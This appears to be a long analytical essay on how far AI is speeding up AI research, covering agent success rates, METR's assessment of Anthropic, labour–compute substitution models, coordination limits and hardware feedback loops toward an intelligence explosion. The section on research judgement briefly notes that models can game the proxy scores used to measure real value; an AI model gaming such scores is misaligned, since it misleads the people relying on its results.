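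To see how these success rates affect the time saved, suppose a researcher spends 20 minutes describing a three-hour task and checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. Delegating saves 21 minutes on average at a success rate of 23%, 63 minutes at 46%, and about two hours at 79%. Doubling the rate from 23% to 46% triples the time saved because describing and checking the task still takes 20 minutes. In practice, a hint can often rescue a failed attempt. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

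Anthropic reports a higher success rate. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude Code sessions succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The two companies' figures are not comparable, because each company uses different tasks and a different definition of success, and each relies on an AI system to classify the sessions, which can mistake a plausible result for a correct one. Researchers may also hold back tasks that they expect an agent to fail at, which inflates the rate, and delegate harder tasks as models improve, which hides some of the progress.

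The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automated research and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this with approval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be automated at the same rate as the earlier ones, but the spread between task types, from 25% to 79%, is a reason to doubt that.

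### Why more code is not more progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

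Even if every line were as good as before, research output would grow less than the amount of code, because research involves more than code. If a 1% increase in code raises a researcher's output by a third of a percent, eight times as much code doubles output, since the cube root of 8 is 2. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. All implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

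Some of the additional code also does work that nobody would otherwise have paid for. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic had not assigned anyone to do it, which suggests that the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. If so, counting them as four years saved overstates their value.

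People's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are also unreliable, as METR found in a randomised trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools on each task. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed they had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

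That result applies to the models of early 2025. METR's February 2026 progress report says that newer models speed developers up, but that METR can no longer measure by how much because its method has stopped working. Many developers refused to join a follow-up trial, or kept certain tasks out of it, because they did not want to do the work without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the cases in which AI helps most. METR's update on the follow-up adds that cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also changed who took part, and that time per task is not a useful measure when a developer runs several agents at once.

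In its May 2026 survey of AI use, METR tried to separate speed from value. Respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work, depending on the question. Looking back, they put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR gives tentative reasons to think even these answers are too high.

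Anthropic's staff report larger gains. The roughly fourfold figure for Claude Mythos Preview, which Cunningham and colleagues used in their calibration, was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. Respondents estimated how much more they produced than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. That wording excludes work like the 800 fixes, but respondents still had to imagine working without AI, which most of them no longer do. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. The forum user wunan relayed a figure for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 but did not believe it, citing METR's 2025 trial.

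| Date | Who answered | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Heavy users at Anthropic, about Claude Opus 4.5 | Median 2 times, mean above 3 times |
| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff, about Claude Mythos Preview | Median about 4 times the output |
| May 2026 | Respondents to METR's survey | Median 3 times the speed, 1.4 to 2 times the value |
| October 2026 | Anthropic staff, about the best internal model | Average about 12 times the speed |

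The October figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had already criticised an earlier company survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The three Anthropic polls covered different groups and asked different questions, so the rise from 2 to 12 may exaggerate the trend, though it would be surprising if none of the rise were real.

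### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best available evidence avoids most of these problems because it is based on the models that the research produces. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they used about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

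The evaluators saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and the dates when most employees could start using them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

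The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

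Mowshowitz points out that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models that followed make a lasting change more plausible. But Anthropic may have had a slow period before October 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper than it is.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR says this may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the index did underrate the earlier models, part of the apparent doubling is a measurement error. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and that gains there may not carry over to more complex work.

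METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR subjectively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this.

If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI help. Removing AI from its research entirely would then slow progress by about 40%. A rule against using new models in research might have roughly this effect at first, or less if it left older models in use. The share AI contributes is still growing, so the same rule would have a larger effect later. For now, AI mostly helps people do research. METR reports that it cannot yet make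 highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

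Readers therefore have to trust METR on how much of the acceleration comes from AI, because the published index doesn't show it. The redacted material may not settle the question, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, a figure that anyone enforcing a cap on research compute would need.

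Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. The confidential version, as Brinsa describes it, had a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference matters because one of Anthropic's early warning safety thresholds applies at a doubling of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

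### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

A doubling of progress and a twelvefold gain in personal speed may sound contradictory, but both could be true. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains how:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 times, because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
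2. Better algorithms need both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute has not sped up, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. After several months, the necessary gain may be about 10 times.

A tenfold gain in this sense means each researcher does ten days of work in one day, which achieves more than hiring ten times as many people would.

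Cotra finds it striking that the result is so close to the 12 times in the Slack polls. But the second step is sensitive to an assumption that nobody has tested well. If compute has a weight of two thirds instead of a half, as in one of the estimates above of the return to research, the gain in labour must be the cube of the gain in algorithms, or 8 to 27 times. The result also depends on how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. If it has sped up by only 1.3 times rather than doubled, the smallest speed-up that would not surprise METR, the first two steps give a gain in labour of 2 to 2.6 times, not far above the gain in value that METR's survey respondents reported.

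## What holds the research loop back

Cotra's estimate of a tenfold gain in labour depends on how far AI labour can make up for scarce experimental compute, which is one of several limits on the research loop. Experimental compute, the difficulty of dividing up work, the exhaustion of easy gains and weak research judgement all constrain the link from more capable AI to better algorithms. Training compute and data constrain the link from better algorithms to more capable AI. Long training runs slow every cycle of the loop.

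### Experimental compute

A company with a million AI researchers would still have to run their experiments on the chips it has. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. This is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one holds back research.

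Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and labour then grows 100-fold while compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, research effort grows about 30-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it nearly doubles, and no amount of extra labour can more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu apply this to a company that has fully automated its research but gets no new chips. If the elasticity is above 1, an intelligence explosion requires only that the return to research exceed 1. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion can happen only if a fixed team of human researchers could have caused one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

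They estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model measures compute in operations, which became much cheaper relative to wages. The companies bought so much more compute that its share of research costs rose, as happens when two inputs are substitutes. The estimated elasticity is 2.58.

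The second model is based on the number of experiments close to the size of a frontier model that a company can afford. These experiments get more expensive as frontier models grow. If training runs become four times as large while compute becomes a third cheaper, each experiment costs about 2.7 times as much. In this model, compute's share of research costs rose because the price of experiments rose faster than wages and companies kept paying it, as they would if experiments and labour were complements. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the two is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

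The two models give opposite results for the same spending because the relevant price fell in one and rose in the other. The data cannot show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. A ratio that is wrong by a constant factor would not bias the results, but one that changed over time could, especially in the second model. The first result is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu used a different method.

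Better evidence could come from an experiment suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, in which companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. Companies could also ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

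But doubling may be too small a change to give a clear answer. In the example above, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 46% if the elasticity is 2 and by 33% if it is 0.5, and managers' guesses are unlikely to be precise enough to tell these apart. A tenfold increase would separate the two cases much better, because it would multiply effort by 4.3 in the first and 1.8 in the second. Researchers would also have to repeat the test with models of different sizes to learn whether larger models need larger experiments.

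The main reply is that better researchers waste less compute. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked AI researchers to imagine an AI company replacing each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The researchers still expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, but they thought the copies could get significantly more out of each experiment through better designs, better priorities and smaller tests.

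Smaller tests help only if their results hold for large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, if a company can learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many. But a one-time improvement of this kind only eases the bottleneck. Removing it would require AI systems to keep getting better at extrapolating.

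### Software gains that need larger training runs

Training compute can also hold back the loop, because some better algorithms help only large models. An influential 2024 estimate put the total gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations responsible. They replaced parts of a small modern language model with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. The improvements they tested added up to less than a tenfold gain. Others described in the literature might add up to another tenfold, so together these improvements could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

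Most of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues compared models at different scales. The transformer, which today's language models use, replaced an older design called the LSTM. To reach a modest level of accuracy, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer, and to reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much. If the trend continues up to the largest training runs of 2023, the switch to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. Correcting the balance between model size and training data accounts for another 3.7-fold gain. Together, these two changes make up about 10 of the nearly 12 doublings in the 3,360-fold total gain that the researchers can explain.

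Some of what looks like software progress is therefore a result of growing compute. Suppose a company uses the same modern design every year but trains ever larger models. Its algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the modern design's advantage over the LSTM increases with scale. There is no such growth when the baseline is an ordinary transformer, so past growth in efficiency is a poor guide to what researchers could achieve with a fixed amount of compute.

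Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capabilities equal training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 makes capabilities ten times higher, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the company gets more compute.

A shortage of compute could also prevent researchers from discovering such algorithms, because an idea that helps only at large scale may look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small test.

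The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), a tiny fraction of what frontier models have. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large models, but suggest this was because companies expected their training runs to grow and so had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers might look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as academic groups already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows whether the return to that kind of research would be as high.

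### Many researchers at once

Even with unlimited chips, a million AI researchers might duplicate each other's work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) compares research with manufacturing. A second identical factory doubles the output of robots, but a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing.

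In the standard growth models, the exponent λ accounts for some duplication, but each doubling of the number of researchers still speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit. Trammell finds this implausible. However many engineers work on a robot factory, they cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds.

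There are two reasons to expect a similar limit in AI research. First, some steps have to wait for others. A company can run a thousand experiments side by side, but it can't start the follow-up experiments until it has the results. Second, researchers have to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and combine them. This is why ten researchers working for a year may achieve less than one equally good researcher working for ten years.

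Trammell calls the tools for dividing and recombining work "parallelisation technology", and gives software for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example. In this model, the scarcer of two things limits progress: research effort, or the technology for using it all at once. There are three possible outcomes after full automation:

- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the limit makes no difference.
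- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, progress may become faster without continuing to accelerate.

An explosion from software alone would still require a return to research of at least 1, but a return above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one.

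Trammell also gives reasons for optimism about coordination. AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share code and results instantly, so switching from people to AI may bring a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. AI researchers can also become smarter instead of more numerous. For now, their similarity is a severe weakness, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Narayanan has the same concern about science in general, where individual researchers produce more with AI but their ideas become more alike.

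Nobody has measured where the limit lies. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem and a fixed amount of time. The fixed time separates the effect of duplicated work from the growing difficulty of the remaining problems, which historical data mix together.

### Easy gains first

A further possibility is that AI agents find certain improvements very quickly and others not at all. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples more cheaply than a person but reaches only the lower branches. Let s be the share of possible improvements within an agent's reach, and let a and h be the amounts of searching that agents and people have done. The share of improvements still to be found is:

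s × e^(−a−h) + (1 − s) × e^(−h)

The first term covers the improvements that both agents and people can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. In the table's example, agents can find 40% of the improvements and search five times as fast as people for the same money.

| Units of money spent | Improvements left if agents search | Improvements left if people search |
|---|---|---|
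| 1 | 75% | 82% |
| 2 | 65% | 67% |
| 3 | 62% | 55% |
| 5 | 60% | 37% |

Agents are ahead of people at first, but they soon run out of improvements they can find, and people overtake them. An agent that does a week's worth of human research therefore cannot do two weeks' worth if the company runs it twice. The best strategy is to use agents until their returns fall to the level of people's, then switch to people. Progress jumps with each new model, then returns to its earlier pace.

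Results from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, fit this pattern. Between May 2024 and early 2026, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human invention, a training method called Muon, reduced training time by 21%, and developers have since used it in much larger models. Two of the improvements found with AI systems saved about 1% each, by using faster library functions and merging steps on the chip.

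In July, METR (2026) used the same contest to find the budget at which people become better value than agents. Interviews with two leading contestants suggested that each further 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 of human labour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR checked them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR put the break-even budget across all the agents at no more than about $3,000. For that money, either an agent or people would find an improvement of about 1.2%.

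These results may understate what AI contributes in practice, because METR tested agents working alone, and people and agents working together may do better than either would alone. The results may also overstate it, because the developers could have trained their models on this contest. Newer models have come out since the test.

The apple-picking model allows for an explosion. In Cunningham and Shetty's version with feedback, the improvements that agents find extend the reach of the next generation. If each extra unit of reach adds 0.8 units in the next generation, the gains shrink over time and add up to five units. If it adds 1.2 units, the gains keep growing. The outcome depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the current agents' reach, which nobody knows. If new models arrive every few months, a series of separate jumps can look like steady acceleration.

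### Growth spurts

Progress can also stall because AI improves one part of a process and not another. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose compute costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A is given by:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each process initially costs 50 units of compute, and AI improves only the second:

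| Doublings of A₂ | Cost of first process | Cost of second process | Total cost | Overall efficiency compared with start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 50 | 6.25 | 56.25 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 50 | 3.125 | 53.125 | 1.88 |

Overall efficiency can at most double, even if the second process becomes free. The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to A₂ equals the second process's share of total cost, so it falls from 50% to 33% after A₂ doubles once and to about 6% after it doubles four times.

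This can end self-sustaining acceleration quickly. With two processes, the total that must exceed 1 has three parts: the direct effect of existing knowledge, the strength of the research loop, and a negative term for the shrinking influence of the second process. If these start at 0.3, 1.5 and −0.5, the total is 1.3 and progress accelerates. After one doubling of A₂, the loop's strength falls to 1.0 and the negative term becomes −0.67. The total is then 0.63, and progress slows down.

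Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, as with code that runs trained models, and least where it takes many, as with new model designs. Some of the work that is easier to check also has limited room for improvement. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Progress can speed up again, however, if a more capable AI also starts improving the work that is harder to check.

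### Research judgement

Deciding which ideas are worth pursuing may be one of the last parts of research that AI takes over. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a forum post from November, tests how much this could matter by dividing research into three steps. Researchers first run small experiments, then try the best result at full scale, and finally find out whether it makes the model more useful in the real world. They need judgement to predict whether a small result will hold at scale ("transfer") and whether a better score reflects real value ("validity").

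AI can practise judging whether a result will transfer to a larger scale, because a larger experiment soon shows whether the prediction was right. Judging validity is harder to learn, because real value is difficult to measure, models can game the scores used as proxies for it, and some answers come only from real-world use.

The post builds on a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI's research judgement improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. A standard deviation here measures how much researchers differ from one another. ronbodkin keeps this rate for transfer but assumes only half a standard deviation for validity. That moves the predicted arrival of AI that outperforms top human experts from June 2027 to February 2029.

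The slower rate is a guess that the post does not support with any measurement. The 20-month difference mainly shows how much forecasts depend on an ability that nobody measures well. Anthropic's test of research decisions does not measure it well either, because the test compared individual next steps within a session, and the results of those steps soon became clear.

Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even after AI can do every task that someone can specify, because they would still do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to define. As a precedent, Narayanan points to software teams that have handed almost all of their coding to AI. These teams release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off.

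How much the remaining human work limits research depends on how quickly it shrinks. If people must do 10% of the work at their usual speed, research can become at most ten times as fast. If better AI cuts that share to 5%, the limit rises to 20 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* formally models this process, with progress making AI labour cheaper and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. When tasks are complements, cheaper AI labour alone soon stops helping, so sustained acceleration depends on the human share continuing to fall.

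### Data and training time

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress beyond 2028. Developers partly get around this with reinforcement learning, which works well in mathematics and programming. It also suits AI research, because agents can quickly test whether a change makes training more efficient. It may work less well in fields such as biology, where feedback is slow and expensive. AI could therefore become much better at AI research without improving as quickly at everything else.

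Training runs can take three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation of models can help build the next. Suppose a new model takes nine months to develop, including three months of training. If AI makes everything except training ten times as fast, development still takes 3.6 months, which is only 2.5 times as fast. Companies can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training run, or by training more efficiently. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

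### Where researchers disagree

In August and September 2025, interviewers asked 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities about automated AI research. Twenty named it as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress gradually from an assistant to an autonomous developer, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies were.

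Company researchers see unreleased models and internal data, so they may know more. They also work for organisations that benefit from high expectations. Access may matter more in future, since 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems to themselves. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, so some participants may have changed their minds.

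Some sceptics accept that AI is improving AI but expect much of the gain to be lost. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls this "lossy self-improvement". Cunningham and Shetty list Lambert among several observers who think agents contribute to frontier research but mostly make the easy improvements.

Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic and prominent academics, argue that none of these frictions would necessarily prevent an explosion. They rely on Ho and Whitfill's estimates for diminishing returns. For tasks that resist automation, they cite a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could still cause an explosion. They call the evidence on compute mixed and say they lack direct evidence on the effect of long training runs.

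This is a good case for taking an explosion seriously, but it mostly covers the frictions one at a time, and their effects can multiply. If scarce experimental compute, poor coordination and weak judgement each left 80% of the research loop's strength, together they would leave about 51%. Even a return to research of 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, would then fall to an effective 0.97, just too low for acceleration to sustain itself after full automation. If each friction left 90%, the effective return would be about 1.4, and acceleration could continue.

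These calculations assume a fixed supply of chips. In practice, companies keep buying more, which eases the shortage of compute for experiments and training but helps much less with coordination or judgement.

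## Chip design, chip production and electricity

AI could also speed up the research and manufacturing behind the chips that AI companies keep buying. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two hardware feedback loops. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds machines for the factories. Better chips provide more compute for AI systems, which then do more of this research. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also take over the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running factories. This loop increases the number of chips even if the designs stop improving.

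These loops matter for any attempt to slow AI. Forethought thinks they could drive an intelligence explosion even if the research loop is too weak to do so alone.

### AI in chip design

Some of the best-known examples of AI in chip design come from Google. Its AlphaChip system uses reinforcement learning to arrange blocks of circuitry, and Google has used the layouts in several generations of its TPU chips. Some outside researchers dispute that AlphaChip outperforms human experts and established design software. AlphaEvolve, the agent that shortened Gemini's training by 1%, also found unnecessary bits in a circuit for multiplying matrices. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that an upcoming TPU would include the simplified circuit.

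AlphaEvolve comes closer to a chip technology loop than AlphaChip does, because the Gemini models behind it run on TPUs. A better Gemini could find further savings, which would make later Gemini models cheaper to train and run. AlphaChip is a specialised system and gains little when general models improve. Both systems handle small parts of the design process, and neither example shows how much sooner a new chip arrives because of AI.

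### Delays from design to power supply

A company can use a better training method on every chip it already owns, but a better chip design helps only as new chips arrive. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. Suppose the stock would otherwise keep doubling at that rate, and a new design made every chip added from today 30% faster. Total compute would then be 15% higher after seven months than without the new design, and about 23% higher after 14 months. In practice the effect would come later, because factories need time to switch to a new design and produce it in large numbers.

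| Step | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Improving an existing AI model after its main training run | Days to months |
| Training a new frontier model | About 3 months |
| Producing a large stock of a new chip | Many months |
| Fitting new manufacturing technology into existing factories | Months, before production starts |
| Building a new chip factory | Years |
| Overcoming shortages of power equipment, grid connections and chip components | 2 to 6 years |

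The last row comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) places six bottlenecks on this timescale: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging. The other rows are Forethought's estimates.

Delays vary within each loop too. A factory can often start making a new Nvidia design straight away, whereas an improvement to ASML's machines helps only after ASML has built the new machines and a chipmaker has installed them. Some delays can overlap, for example when a company orders transformers while a factory is still making the company's chips.

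Forethought also expects AI to automate hardware work later than software research. AI companies can collect training data from their own researchers, but much of the knowledge in chip research is held at other companies, where experienced specialists pass it on to apprentices. Hardware tasks are also more varied than software tasks, and checking a result often takes a physical experiment. Chip production also requires advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

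### Three loops and their chances of accelerating

The hardware loops start late but may be stronger once they are running. For each loop, Forethought asks whether doubling the inputs would more than double the output, which is required for acceleration. The table gives Forethought's estimates of the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself after full automation, and of how far each could go before reaching physical limits.

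| Loop | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone | Evidence | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 50% | Doubling research input gives about 1.2 doublings of output (range 0.4 to 3.6) | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | About 65% | Doubling all research inputs has given about 5 doublings of computing per dollar | A millionfold |
| Chip production | About 80% | Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

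Effective compute combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the software that uses it.

The historical record alone would suggest a figure above 65% for chip technology, since five doublings is well above the threshold of one. The estimate is lower for two reasons. The record reflects all the industry's research spending, including equipment and materials, while this loop automates only the thinking. Returns may also fall as chips approach physical limits. How much to deduct for each is a matter of judgement.

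The 80% figure for chip production is not based on historical data, because no industry has ever run entirely on robots that build more robots. Forethought argues that doubling such an industry's inputs would roughly double its output, and that any improvement in the robots would raise output further. Scarcer raw materials would reduce these gains, though innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past.

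Forethought estimates a chance of about 75% that software and chip technology together could sustain acceleration, and about 90% for all three loops. If the 50% and 65% estimates were independent, the chance that at least one of the two loops could sustain acceleration would be about 83%. The combined chance could be even higher, because two loops that are each too weak alone might still succeed together. The 75% estimate therefore makes sense only if the loops are likely to fail for some of the same reasons. Forethought calls its numbers very rough. They also leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower.

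The limits are even less certain than the probabilities. The trillionfold gain in software includes a factor of about ten million that depends on AI learning more efficiently than the human brain. Chips are likely to improve only about a hundredfold within the current technology. Each hardware loop therefore has less room to improve on Earth than software does, but the hardware loops could continue after software progress has stalled. Together they could increase compute 100-billionfold, which would take about 21 years even at the current rate of one doubling every seven months.

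Forethought describes three scenarios that it finds plausible:

- **Gradual:** Neither software nor chip technology is enough for acceleration, so progress depends on all three loops. It starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast.
- **Bumpy:** Software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows down. Hardware later brings another acceleration, which starts slowly.
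- **Rapid:** Software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI finds ways to build chips and factories faster, so the hardware loops take over before progress visibly slows.

In the first two scenarios, AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion. Compared with an explosion from software alone, these scenarios would also involve more companies and countries, including chipmakers and their suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

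### An economy of connected research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines software, hardware and the wider economy in one growth model. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips can run more AI researchers, some of which improve software, and better software lets the same chips do more hardware research. Automation also raises economic output, part of which pays for more chips and research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, if these technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues built on this work when deriving their three-channel condition.

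A simplified version of the condition shows how the loops add up:

f_Y + r_H × f_H + r_S × f_S > 1

Here f is the share of human tasks that AI has taken over in ordinary production (Y), hardware research (H) and software research (S), and r is the return to research in each research sector. The left side gives the number of further doublings of AI labour that eventually follow from one doubling. For instance, if AI does 5% of hardware research and the return is 5, doubling AI labour leads to a quarter of a doubling in computing per dollar.

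The next table uses a hardware return of 5, which is Forethought's historical figure, and a software return of 1, as in the 15% calibration.

| Tasks that AI does | Ordinary production | Hardware research | Software research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% everywhere | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 8% everywhere | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| 15% everywhere | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| All software research, nothing else | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
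| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

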